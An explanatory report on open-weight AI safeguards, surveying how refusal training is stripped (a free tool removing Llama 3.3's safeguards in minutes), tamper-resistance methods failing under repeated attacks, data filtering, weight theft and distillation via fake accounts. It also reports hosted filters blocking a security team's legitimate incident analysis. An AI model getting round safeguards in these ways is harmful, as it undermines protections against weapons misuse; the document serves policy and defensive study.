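A user's report on Moonshot AI's model page shows that the two-server setup for Kimi K3 works. It needed some technical fixes and took 13 minutes to start. It produced 16.8 tokens a second for one request, or 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests. At $42 an hour, a lone user would pay roughly $690 per million tokens, and users fully sharing the system would pay about $79. GMI Cloud puts the cheapest host of Kimi K2.6, a smaller model, at $1.44 per million tokens. That price mixes input and output tokens, so the comparison is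 rough, but the gap is large enough to push most ordinary users towards hosts. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants* reports that analysts also expect few users to run Kimi K3 themselves.

The cost of renting servers is a much weaker barrier to someone with a specific harmful aim. Anthropic expects a novice building a weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. At the single-user speed, a hundred 5,000-token answers would take a little over eight hours and cost about $345 in rent, plus setup time. The larger obstacles are having the skill to set up the servers and being willing to rent them under some identity. The rental company supplies the machines but doesn't run the model, so it has no filter on the prompts or answers, and confidential computing can prevent it from seeing the prompts.

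Smaller and compressed models weaken the barrier further. Alpha Insights' *Kimi K2.5* quotes the developer Alex Cheema, who in January 2026 ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at 24 tokens a second on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. By the arithmetic above, GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per parameter would fit in the memory of one. Featherless AI's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally* also covers compressed versions of that model. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would still need about 700 GB and would probably be noticeably worse.

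Organisations with their own servers can leave a hosted service when its filter blocks their work. *Hugging Face's AI Security Team Couldn't Use AI to Investigate* (Callahan, 2026) describes how the model-sharing company Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in in July 2026. Commercial models' safeguards blocked the team's requests for containing real attack code, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure instead. Callahan's outlet is a weak source and the details need caution, but the episode illustrates that skilled teams with hardware don't have to rely on hosts, whether they are defending a system or attacking one.

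### Whether commercial hosts filter open models

The people who use a host because running the model themselves is too expensive or difficult are mostly casual users, small firms and novices. Filters work best against novices, so a filter at the host could do some good even though the weights are public.

There is little evidence on how many hosts of open models run a filter. NVIDIA, which offers a hosted trial of Kimi K3, leaves guardrails to users. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn organisations running open models that they may have to supply the controls a closed model's provider would handle. Neither source shows what the typical host does. A host may also screen for some harms, such as sexual images of children, but not others.

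A host's filter also has limited effect when other companies serve the same model. GMI Cloud counted nine companies offering Kimi K2.6. A user blocked by one can try another, and a host that refuses legitimate biology questions risks losing customers to hosts that answer them. Hosts would need a shared standard or outside pressure to avoid these problems.

Kimi K3's licence could let Moonshot AI put pressure on some hosts. A company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months. Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners. Earlier Kimi licences required only that very large services display the model's name, according to Willison (2026). GLM-5.2's MIT licence places almost no restrictions on hosts.

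The Kimi K3 licence doesn't require filtering. It requires users to obey applicable law, and the new provision seems to be about money. But Moonshot could require filtering in its separate agreements with hosts. This would be more likely to work than a similar requirement in a licence for private users, because Moonshot would know who the hosts were, could send test prompts to their services and could refuse them the next model. It still couldn't shut off the model at a host that already had the weights.

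The revenue threshold is low enough to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Together AI, an American host, already serves Kimi models under a partnership with Moonshot. Interconnected argues that American officials would find it easier to restrict a commercial deal with a Chinese company than the download of a public file. A government could also use these contracts to press for filters, but only at hosts large enough to need a contract.

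## Safeguards built into the weights, compared with filters

When someone runs a model without its filter, the only protection left is what the developer trained into the weights. Removing that protection takes at least some work. A person can strip out a model's habit of refusing within minutes, but teaching it a subject it never learned takes data that may be hard to get. Casper and colleagues point out that people can undo any safeguard of this kind with enough further training on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make removal more trouble than it is worth.

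### Learned refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous questions, but it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can regain access to that knowledge by retraining the model to comply or by editing the weights to suppress refusals.

Dombrowski and colleagues used their toolkit to test the effect of removing safeguards from two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model questions about biological weapons before and after removing its safeguards. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with as many as 95%.

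The team tested knowledge separately, using the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover subjects that a weapon-maker would need to understand. Scores rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, compared with 25% for guessing, and removing the safeguards hardly changed them.

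To combine the two results, the team multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions answered correctly

A model that knows 85% of the answers scores about 0.04 if it complies 5% of the time and about 0.81 if it complies 95% of the time. The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores before and after the safeguards are removed, and it grew with model size in both families. Most of the intact models scored low whatever their size, because the larger ones knew more but still refused. Llama 3.3 was the exception, complying much more often than the others in its family. A developer who tested only the intact models would have missed most of the increase in danger with size.

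The multiplication is crude because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may overstate the danger. The models are also old by now, and their developers hadn't tried to make the safeguards hard to remove. But a more recent model can also lose its refusals and keep its capability. In worst-case tests before the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% and kept its performance on a hard science benchmark (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

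Removing the safeguards built into a model's weights no longer takes a research team. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which carries the Financial Times' account, reports that the altered model answered questions about a biological toxin that the original had refused. Llama 3.3 was a fairly easy target because the unaltered model already complied often in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues. Newer models haven't been much harder, though. The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

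Weidmann also said that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and the number of downloads isn't the number of users, since one person may download several models or the same one repeatedly. Many users probably want nothing worse than a model that will write violent fiction. Still, the published copies matter more than the ten minutes it takes to remove the safeguards, because someone who downloads a copy doesn't have to remove anything. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models". GitHub, which hosts the tool, said it doesn't ban code with educational value merely because someone could misuse it.

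After a model's weights are released, refusal training still stops people who use the original model unmodified and don't know, or don't care, that an altered version exists. It therefore provides slightly more protection than a filter does.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. The best-known early attempt is Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR first scrambles the model's internal representation of weapons knowledge, then trains the model further to try to limit how much of that knowledge an attacker can recover by retraining. The team tested TAR against 28 simulated attackers and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of retraining, where each step is one small update to the weights.

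Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of those attacks with TAR's own code on its published eight-billion-parameter model. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which determine chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Changing only the seed was enough to make the defence fail.

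Qi and colleagues found the same problem in Representation Noising, a similar method. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker retrained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with the examples shuffled. At two of the settings they tried, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. The original figure was accurate, but it came from a single run. An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result, so the strength of a defence depends on its worst run.

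Small changes to the training software or the format of the test questions also altered the results. Qi and colleagues compare safeguard claims to safe ratings. A "TL-15" safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the label doesn't mean that the safe can't be opened. Claims about models could likewise specify the kind of attack, the amount of training and the number of attempts. By that standard TAR may still have some value, and Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may make attacks harder in some cases. But the evidence doesn't justify publishing a dangerous model on the grounds that TAR protects it.

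*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that later defences haven't solved the problem. One likely reason is that all these methods try to suppress knowledge the model already has.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid that difficulty by never teaching the model the dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model got all the text, and the others got versions without the documents most relevant to biological weapons.

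The team filtered the text in two stages:

1. A program checked every document against a list of technical terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in.
2. A small classifier read the remainder and judged whether each document was about dangerous biology or only happened to use the vocabulary.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, which was between 8% and 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

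A training data filter is also a classifier, but the developer runs it once, before training the model. A later operator can't switch it off because the filtered material has already been left out of training, which leaves a gap in the model's knowledge.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that kept models from guessing based on the list of options. The team rewrote the questions because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test.

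The team then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on the kind of biology papers filtered out of their original training data. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences that developers add after training. They also didn't regain the knowledge when the team retrained them on Wikipedia articles, as a company might retrain a model on its own documents. By contrast, circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up, quickly stopped working.

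Each ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 processors, which is about $88 in rent at the GMI Cloud price of $2.60 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and the accompanying collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons material. A collection that taught real weapons work would probably be harder to assemble, and the people most able to assemble it need the model least. Nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

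Filtered models can also use facts they haven't learned if the prompt contains them. They did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when they could read the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking closed this gap, and the two defences together did best across the attacks. No model withstood an attack that combined retraining with text supplied in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the dangerous document with a search engine could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is partly right, but a novice may not understand the document, and language models are good at explaining technical documents to novices. How much protection remains depends on how much of the dangerous knowledge is published and how much exists only as laboratory experience.

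The same gap could be useful on a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could serve everyone a model that lacks knowledge of sensitive biology, and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for vetted users. A host would have to control the database, but someone who stole the weights wouldn't get the knowledge.

Filtering training data seems to work only for removing knowledge. When other teams removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact, whereas technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, raised a related worry in the Financial Times account that a model that has never seen dangerous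 material may not recognise when someone is using it for harm.

### What happened with gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with weaker results. It reused an earlier model's filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but had trained on the full biology datasets. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, which suggests that cutting the data made little difference.

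Wallace and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because, if halving the data made no difference, an attacker who restored the missing half probably wouldn't gain much. That may be true, but it also means that the model already had most of the knowledge the data could provide.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they filtered to different degrees. O'Brien and colleagues removed every harmful document they could identify, along with many harmless ones. OpenAI left about half of the material in several datasets, and facts that appear in many papers will mostly survive a cut of that size. The comparison with o4-mini also wasn't controlled, and the two models may have differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, and they complain that companies seldom publish how much data they removed.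 An outsider therefore learns very little from the statement "We filtered the training data", which could describe either study.

Strict filtering is also difficult at scale. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that labelling harmful text is expensive and that larger models learn more from each example. A few mislabelled documents might be enough to teach a large model harmful material, even if a small model would learn nothing from them.

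### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also denies useful knowledge to everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but training a leading model even once is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get both from a single training run. The software company AE Studio and Anthropic collaborated on the work.

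A language model consists of many layers, each of which transforms the numbers that it receives from the one before. GRAM adds a small extra module to each layer for every sensitive subject. With h as the layer's input, the output of the altered part is:

core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + …

Each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always updates, while the core updates only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most virology-specific knowledge should therefore end up in the module. Setting m₁ to 0 switches the module off, and deleting the module is permanent.

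Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They scored each model by the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model would need to predict text on the subject equally well. With its modules deleted, the GRAM model did about as badly on the missing subjects as models trained on data filtered to exclude them, and nearly as well as an ordinary model on everything else. Five separate filtered models would have taken five times as much training.

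A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject, did about as well as GRAM when every document had the right label. GRAM did better when the team labelled only half the data. It then scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for ordinary filtering. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has started to specialise, it also absorbs much of what the unlabelled documents on its subject teach. If they are right, this would partly answer the worry about mislabelled text.

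A model that scores 0.60 is still far from ignorant of the subject. In small models, much of the ability to predict a virology paper is general ability to predict English, which no one wants to remove. The gap between missing and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. The team also used only about half a million tokens to try to restore the missing knowledge, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and expects that a more determined attacker would recover some of it.

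GRAM could be used for both open and hosted models. A developer could delete the dangerous modules and publish the rest, or keep the whole model on its servers and switch modules on for vetted customers. In the second case, the operator's software would control access to the modules, and a thief who copied the complete weights would get them too. AE Studio says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the research in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

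### Making a subject hard to learn

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn it later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a method intended to prevent this. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The method adjusts a model before release so that text on a forbidden subject produces almost no gradient in the parts of the network that would otherwise learn it.

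The researchers first tested four standard "unlearning" methods on a model with two billion parameters, using facts about invented authors that the model had never seen. The methods made it even less able to produce such facts. The researchers then trained it on new facts about the same authors. On a scale of how much of the text the model could reproduce, one version rose from 0.112 to 0.326 and another from 0.032 to 0.257. The methods fell short because they had changed the model's answers without making it learn much more slowly.

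Li and colleagues report that sealing resists later training better than unlearning does, across several model families. They don't count an attack as successful if it ruins the model's general usefulness, which is reasonable when considering a company's chatbot but less so when considering an attacker with one narrow purpose. After what happened to TAR, it would be sensible to wait for outsiders to repeat the tests before relying on the results.

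### How much survives release

| Safeguard | What removal took, or what the safeguard withstood | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier filter | Removal takes nothing: the operator leaves it out | Applies at any size |
| Learned refusal | Under ten minutes with a free tool, or a download | 405 billion parameters |
| TAR | Claimed to withstand 5,000 steps, but failed in repeated tests | 8 billion |
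| Strictly filtered data | Withstood 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, but not supplied text plus retraining | 6.9 billion |
| Deleted modules | Withstood retraining on 0.5 million tokens, with some recovery | 5 billion |

Publishing the weights removes a filter completely for everyone who has a copy. It only weakens safeguards built into the weights, by an amount that depends on the copy holder's skill, money and data. However, the strongest results for these safeguards come from the smallest models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues found that data filtering worked better as models grew, but they mostly had accurate labels, and Shilov and colleagues are concerned about what happens without them. Nobody can say whether the benefit of scale outweighs the effect of inaccurate labels until someone trains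 a leading model on strictly filtered data and lets outsiders attack it.

How well filtering training data works also depends on the subject. Dangerous biology is a fairly good candidate because much of it is specialised knowledge in papers that a word list can find. Skill at breaking into computers is probably much harder to leave out, because it draws on ordinary programming, reading other people's code and finding bugs, and few people would want a model without those skills. The same text often teaches both attack and defence, which is why Hugging Face's security team had to show a model real attack code to investigate a break-in.

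Whether filtering can limit hacking without harming cybersecurity is an open question for Casper and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues accept that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them. GRAM had a cybersecurity module, but the test measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject. The core had still learned from a large collection of ordinary code, so a model without the module might still be quite good at finding a flaw in a program even if it predicted those papers badly. For cyber skills, the main safeguard developers can currently build into published weights is therefore refusal, which takes minutes to remove.

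## Theft, leaks and distillation, and why filters need weight security

For skills that are hard to leave out of a model, such as hacking, a developer's best protection is to keep the weights closed and run a filter on its own servers. This works only while nobody else has the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without the filter.

### How much harm gets past the filter

Let H be the harm that would follow if every attempt at misuse met an unfiltered model. Let b be the share of attempts that the filter stops, and p the chance that the weights reach the same people who would otherwise have to go through the filter. If the weights stay secret, a share 1 − b of the attempts succeeds. If they get out, every attempt meets an unfiltered model. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

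expected harm = H[(1 − p)(1 − b) + p]

The result never falls below pH, however good the filter is. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

| Share the filter stops (b) | Chance the weights get out (p) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.145H |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.109H |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.100H |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.098H |
| 0 | 0.05 | H |

Raising b from 0.95 to 0.99 takes a lot of work, because the filter's misses have to fall to a fifth of their current level. Halving p helps slightly more than that, and slightly more than even a perfect filter would.

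Weight security isn't always the priority. If f is the share of attempts that the filter misses (1 − b), the bracket becomes f + p − fp, which is symmetric in f and p. A one-in-ten chance of losing the weights therefore adds as much risk as a filter that misses one attempt in ten, and a developer gains most by reducing whichever is larger. In the table's last row there is no filter, so guarding the weights does nothing against this kind of misuse because people can ask the hosted model.

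The formula's simplifications can overstate or understate the harm. A leak late in a model's life exposes the model only for the time that remains, which makes an early estimate of p too pessimistic. But people with their own copy can try as often as they like without being banned, so the harm after a leak may exceed H.

### Who ends up with a stolen copy

The definition of p assumes that stolen weights will reach the people the filter was meant to stop, and that assumption needs testing. Filters work best against novices, who don't break into data centres themselves. Someone else has to steal the weights, and a copy then has to reach the novices.

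A government that steals a leading model has good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing the weights would give them to rivals and reveal the theft. But the model could still leak, since governments also fail to protect their secrets. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting model weights lists several American intelligence agencies among the bodies that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2017 WikiLeaks announced it had obtained a collection of the CIA's hacking tools.

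A criminal group would want money, and it would probably earn more by running the model and selling access than by selling the weights, which buyers could resell. Selling access would also suit novices, who wouldn't need their own servers. A leaker who posts the weights reaches everyone with the hardware to run the model, and anyone willing to host it for others.

These differences can matter more than the likelihood of theft. Suppose that at most one of the three thefts happens, and take some more invented numbers:

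| Thief | Chance of theft | Chance the copy reaches the people the filter stops | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Criminal group | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Leaker | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Here p is 0.05, although the chance of some theft is 0.26. The leaker is a tenth as likely as the state to get the weights but contributes twice as much to p. This figure excludes the state's own use of the model, because a filter was unlikely to stop an intelligence service for long. The state's use is a separate, and possibly bigger, reason to guard the weights.

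### Leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In both cases, anyone could then download the model file.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them online. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong model of unclear origin to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

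In both cases the company had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its systems. Putting closed weights on customers' machines without locking them creates a similar risk, because the customers' employees could leak them.

Several later cases involved secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and on the software that lets thousands of chips work together. Someone with stolen weights would need this sort of knowledge to serve a large model well.

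Prosecutors have also charged a former OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room. They allege that he hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A recording could capture a description of the model's design, though not terabytes of weights. A thief also needs the design to run the weights, and RAND considers it harder to protect because an engineer can carry it out in their head.

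In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. Spider's Web's *Ich technologia miała być ściśle tajna. Internet już znalazł dziurę* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group used the permissions of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor and information from earlier data leaks to guess where the model was hosted. They reached it on the day Anthropic announced the restricted programme, and used it only for simple jobs such as making websites to avoid detection. Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had got into its main systems.

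This group stole access and not weights, so a company could still close the account or add a filter.

The lack of a well-known theft of a leading company's weights would be weak evidence that p is low. According to RAND, most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

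### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for a study that lists 38 ways to steal a company's model weights, grouped into nine categories. Attackers have already used most of the 38 against real systems of some kind. Many are mundane, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, planting an employee and armed break-ins. One USB cable, sold commercially for $180, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

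The study then defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
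| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production, eight layers |

RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that prioritized the theft.

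They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software can ease this conflict by letting researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy its weights.

Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. If a company guards its main servers well but keeps a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere, a thief will go for the copy. This affects p whenever a closed model also runs on a cloud partner's machines or at a customer's premises.

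In the invented example above, a company that reached SL3 would mostly remove the threat from the criminal and the leaker, but not from the state. Its filter would then be worthwhile only if the state keeps its copy to itself. Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached, because the company has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret. RAND says its experts generally understood that many organisations had adopted a good part of the measures for the lower levels. It offers the levels as a rough guide for comparison, not as a pass-or-fail test.

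### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and its successor

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling catastrophic risks, originally tied filters and weight security to the same capability threshold. Anthropic explains that if a model passed that threshold, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against both misuse and theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

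Anthropic put this into practice in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model requires ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the standard as a precaution.

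Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both weight security and deployment safeguards. The deployment safeguards used Constitutional Classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to patch newly discovered jailbreaks within days or weeks. It also said that the filters were consistent across other companies' environments. This matters because users could avoid the filters on Anthropic's own service if a partner offered the same model without them.

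The security half consisted of more than 100 controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved programs. The control most specific to AI limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

Limiting how fast data can leave a system makes large weight files slow to steal. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,561 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in about three and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but would need nearly five months at a megabit per second, during which the defenders might notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker who had thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

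Some of RAND's experts called this type of control extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use. A thief could compress the weights to steal them faster. If advanced intruders really do go unnoticed for years, five months may not be too long for a patient one.

ASL-3 was primarily meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It wasn't built to stop a determined intelligence service, and Anthropic listed more sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had to work on. Leaving out states is defensible if the main worry is a novice with a biology degree, because a state is unlikely to give that person stolen weights. The gap for insiders is harder to defend, given how the Mistral model leaked.

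Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. The old version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind less careful rivals.

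In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds that the ASL-3 measures should continue to apply to all of Anthropic's models and that security must now also cover insiders. For the industry as a whole, the policy recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and cites RAND's SL4.

That recommendation goes far beyond ASL-3, since SL4 is meant to withstand most state operations. But a recommendation to an industry lowers p only if companies follow it. The old promise to pause also gave outsiders a clearer way to check whether Anthropic had kept its word.

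Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies heavily on periodic risk reports, with provisions for external review. Anthropic says an April amendment gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Outside review could be a real improvement if reviewers can examine the security itself, which the public can't do.

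### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and for the physical infrastructure behind them. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires signatories to say which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects.

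The code's duty to protect a model ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption fits the formula, since guarding a model's weights does little good if people can download a more capable model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, takes a lighter approach. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state, only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

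Neither law requires a developer to show that its weights are secure enough to justify relying on its filter. A company could meet California's requirement by accurately describing modest security, and still cite an excellent filter as its main protection against misuse.

### Distillation

A competitor can also use distillation to copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights. It sends the model (the teacher) a large number of prompts and trains its own model (the student) on the replies. RAND includes distillation among the 38 attack vectors, although the experts agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible AI-specific attacks are.

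A student model trained on a teacher's replies doesn't get the teacher's filter, because the replies don't contain it. The student may learn some of the teacher's refusals if the training examples include them, but people can remove those as they would from any other model.

A filter does limit what the student can learn directly. In the notation used earlier, the student learns from F(M)(x) and never sees M(x), so an answer that the filter withholds can't become a training example. Theft has no such limit, because the thief gets M itself.

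But much of a model's usefulness to a weapon-maker comes from general abilities, such as reasoning through a long problem or explaining a technical paper. A student model can learn these from answers to harmless prompts, which a weapons filter isn't designed to block, and it can learn the biology from papers in its own training data. A filter probably limits the student even less for hacking, because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

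To stop distillation, a developer has to look at who is sending queries and how many they send, since each prompt may be harmless on its own. One of the measures for SL3 is a limit on how many queries a user can send with the same login details. A competitor can get around this by using more accounts.

The formula can take distillation into account. Let d be the chance that the same people get a student as dangerous as the teacher, and treat d as independent of p. The filter then helps only if neither event happens:

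expected harm = H[1 − b(1 − p)(1 − d)]

If b is 0.95 and p and d are both 0.10, again as illustrative values, expected harm is about 0.23H, up from 0.145H without distillation. A weaker student model would add less harm. Stronger weight security does not reduce d.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The best-known distillation accusations concern Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to distill Claude. By Anthropic's count, the three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and Moonshot had more than 3.4 million of them. Across all the accounts, that averages fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. In April, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began sharing data on distillation attempts.

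Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, then accused the company of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between several ways of accessing American models and avoid detection. Kratsios cited information held by the American authorities. He said that lawful distillation, used to make smaller and more efficient models, has an important role in open innovation, and that he objected to covert, large-scale distillation to take proprietary technology.

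K3's own behaviour also raised suspicion. Users shared a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis that found it did so in a significant share of its answers. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model trained on enough of it might pick up the name even if its developer never queried Claude. The name also doesn't show which Claude model the text came from.

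Other researchers objected within days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they cited the lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can invent new methods and also train on a competitor's answers. Beijing had already dismissed similar complaints from American companies as groundless.

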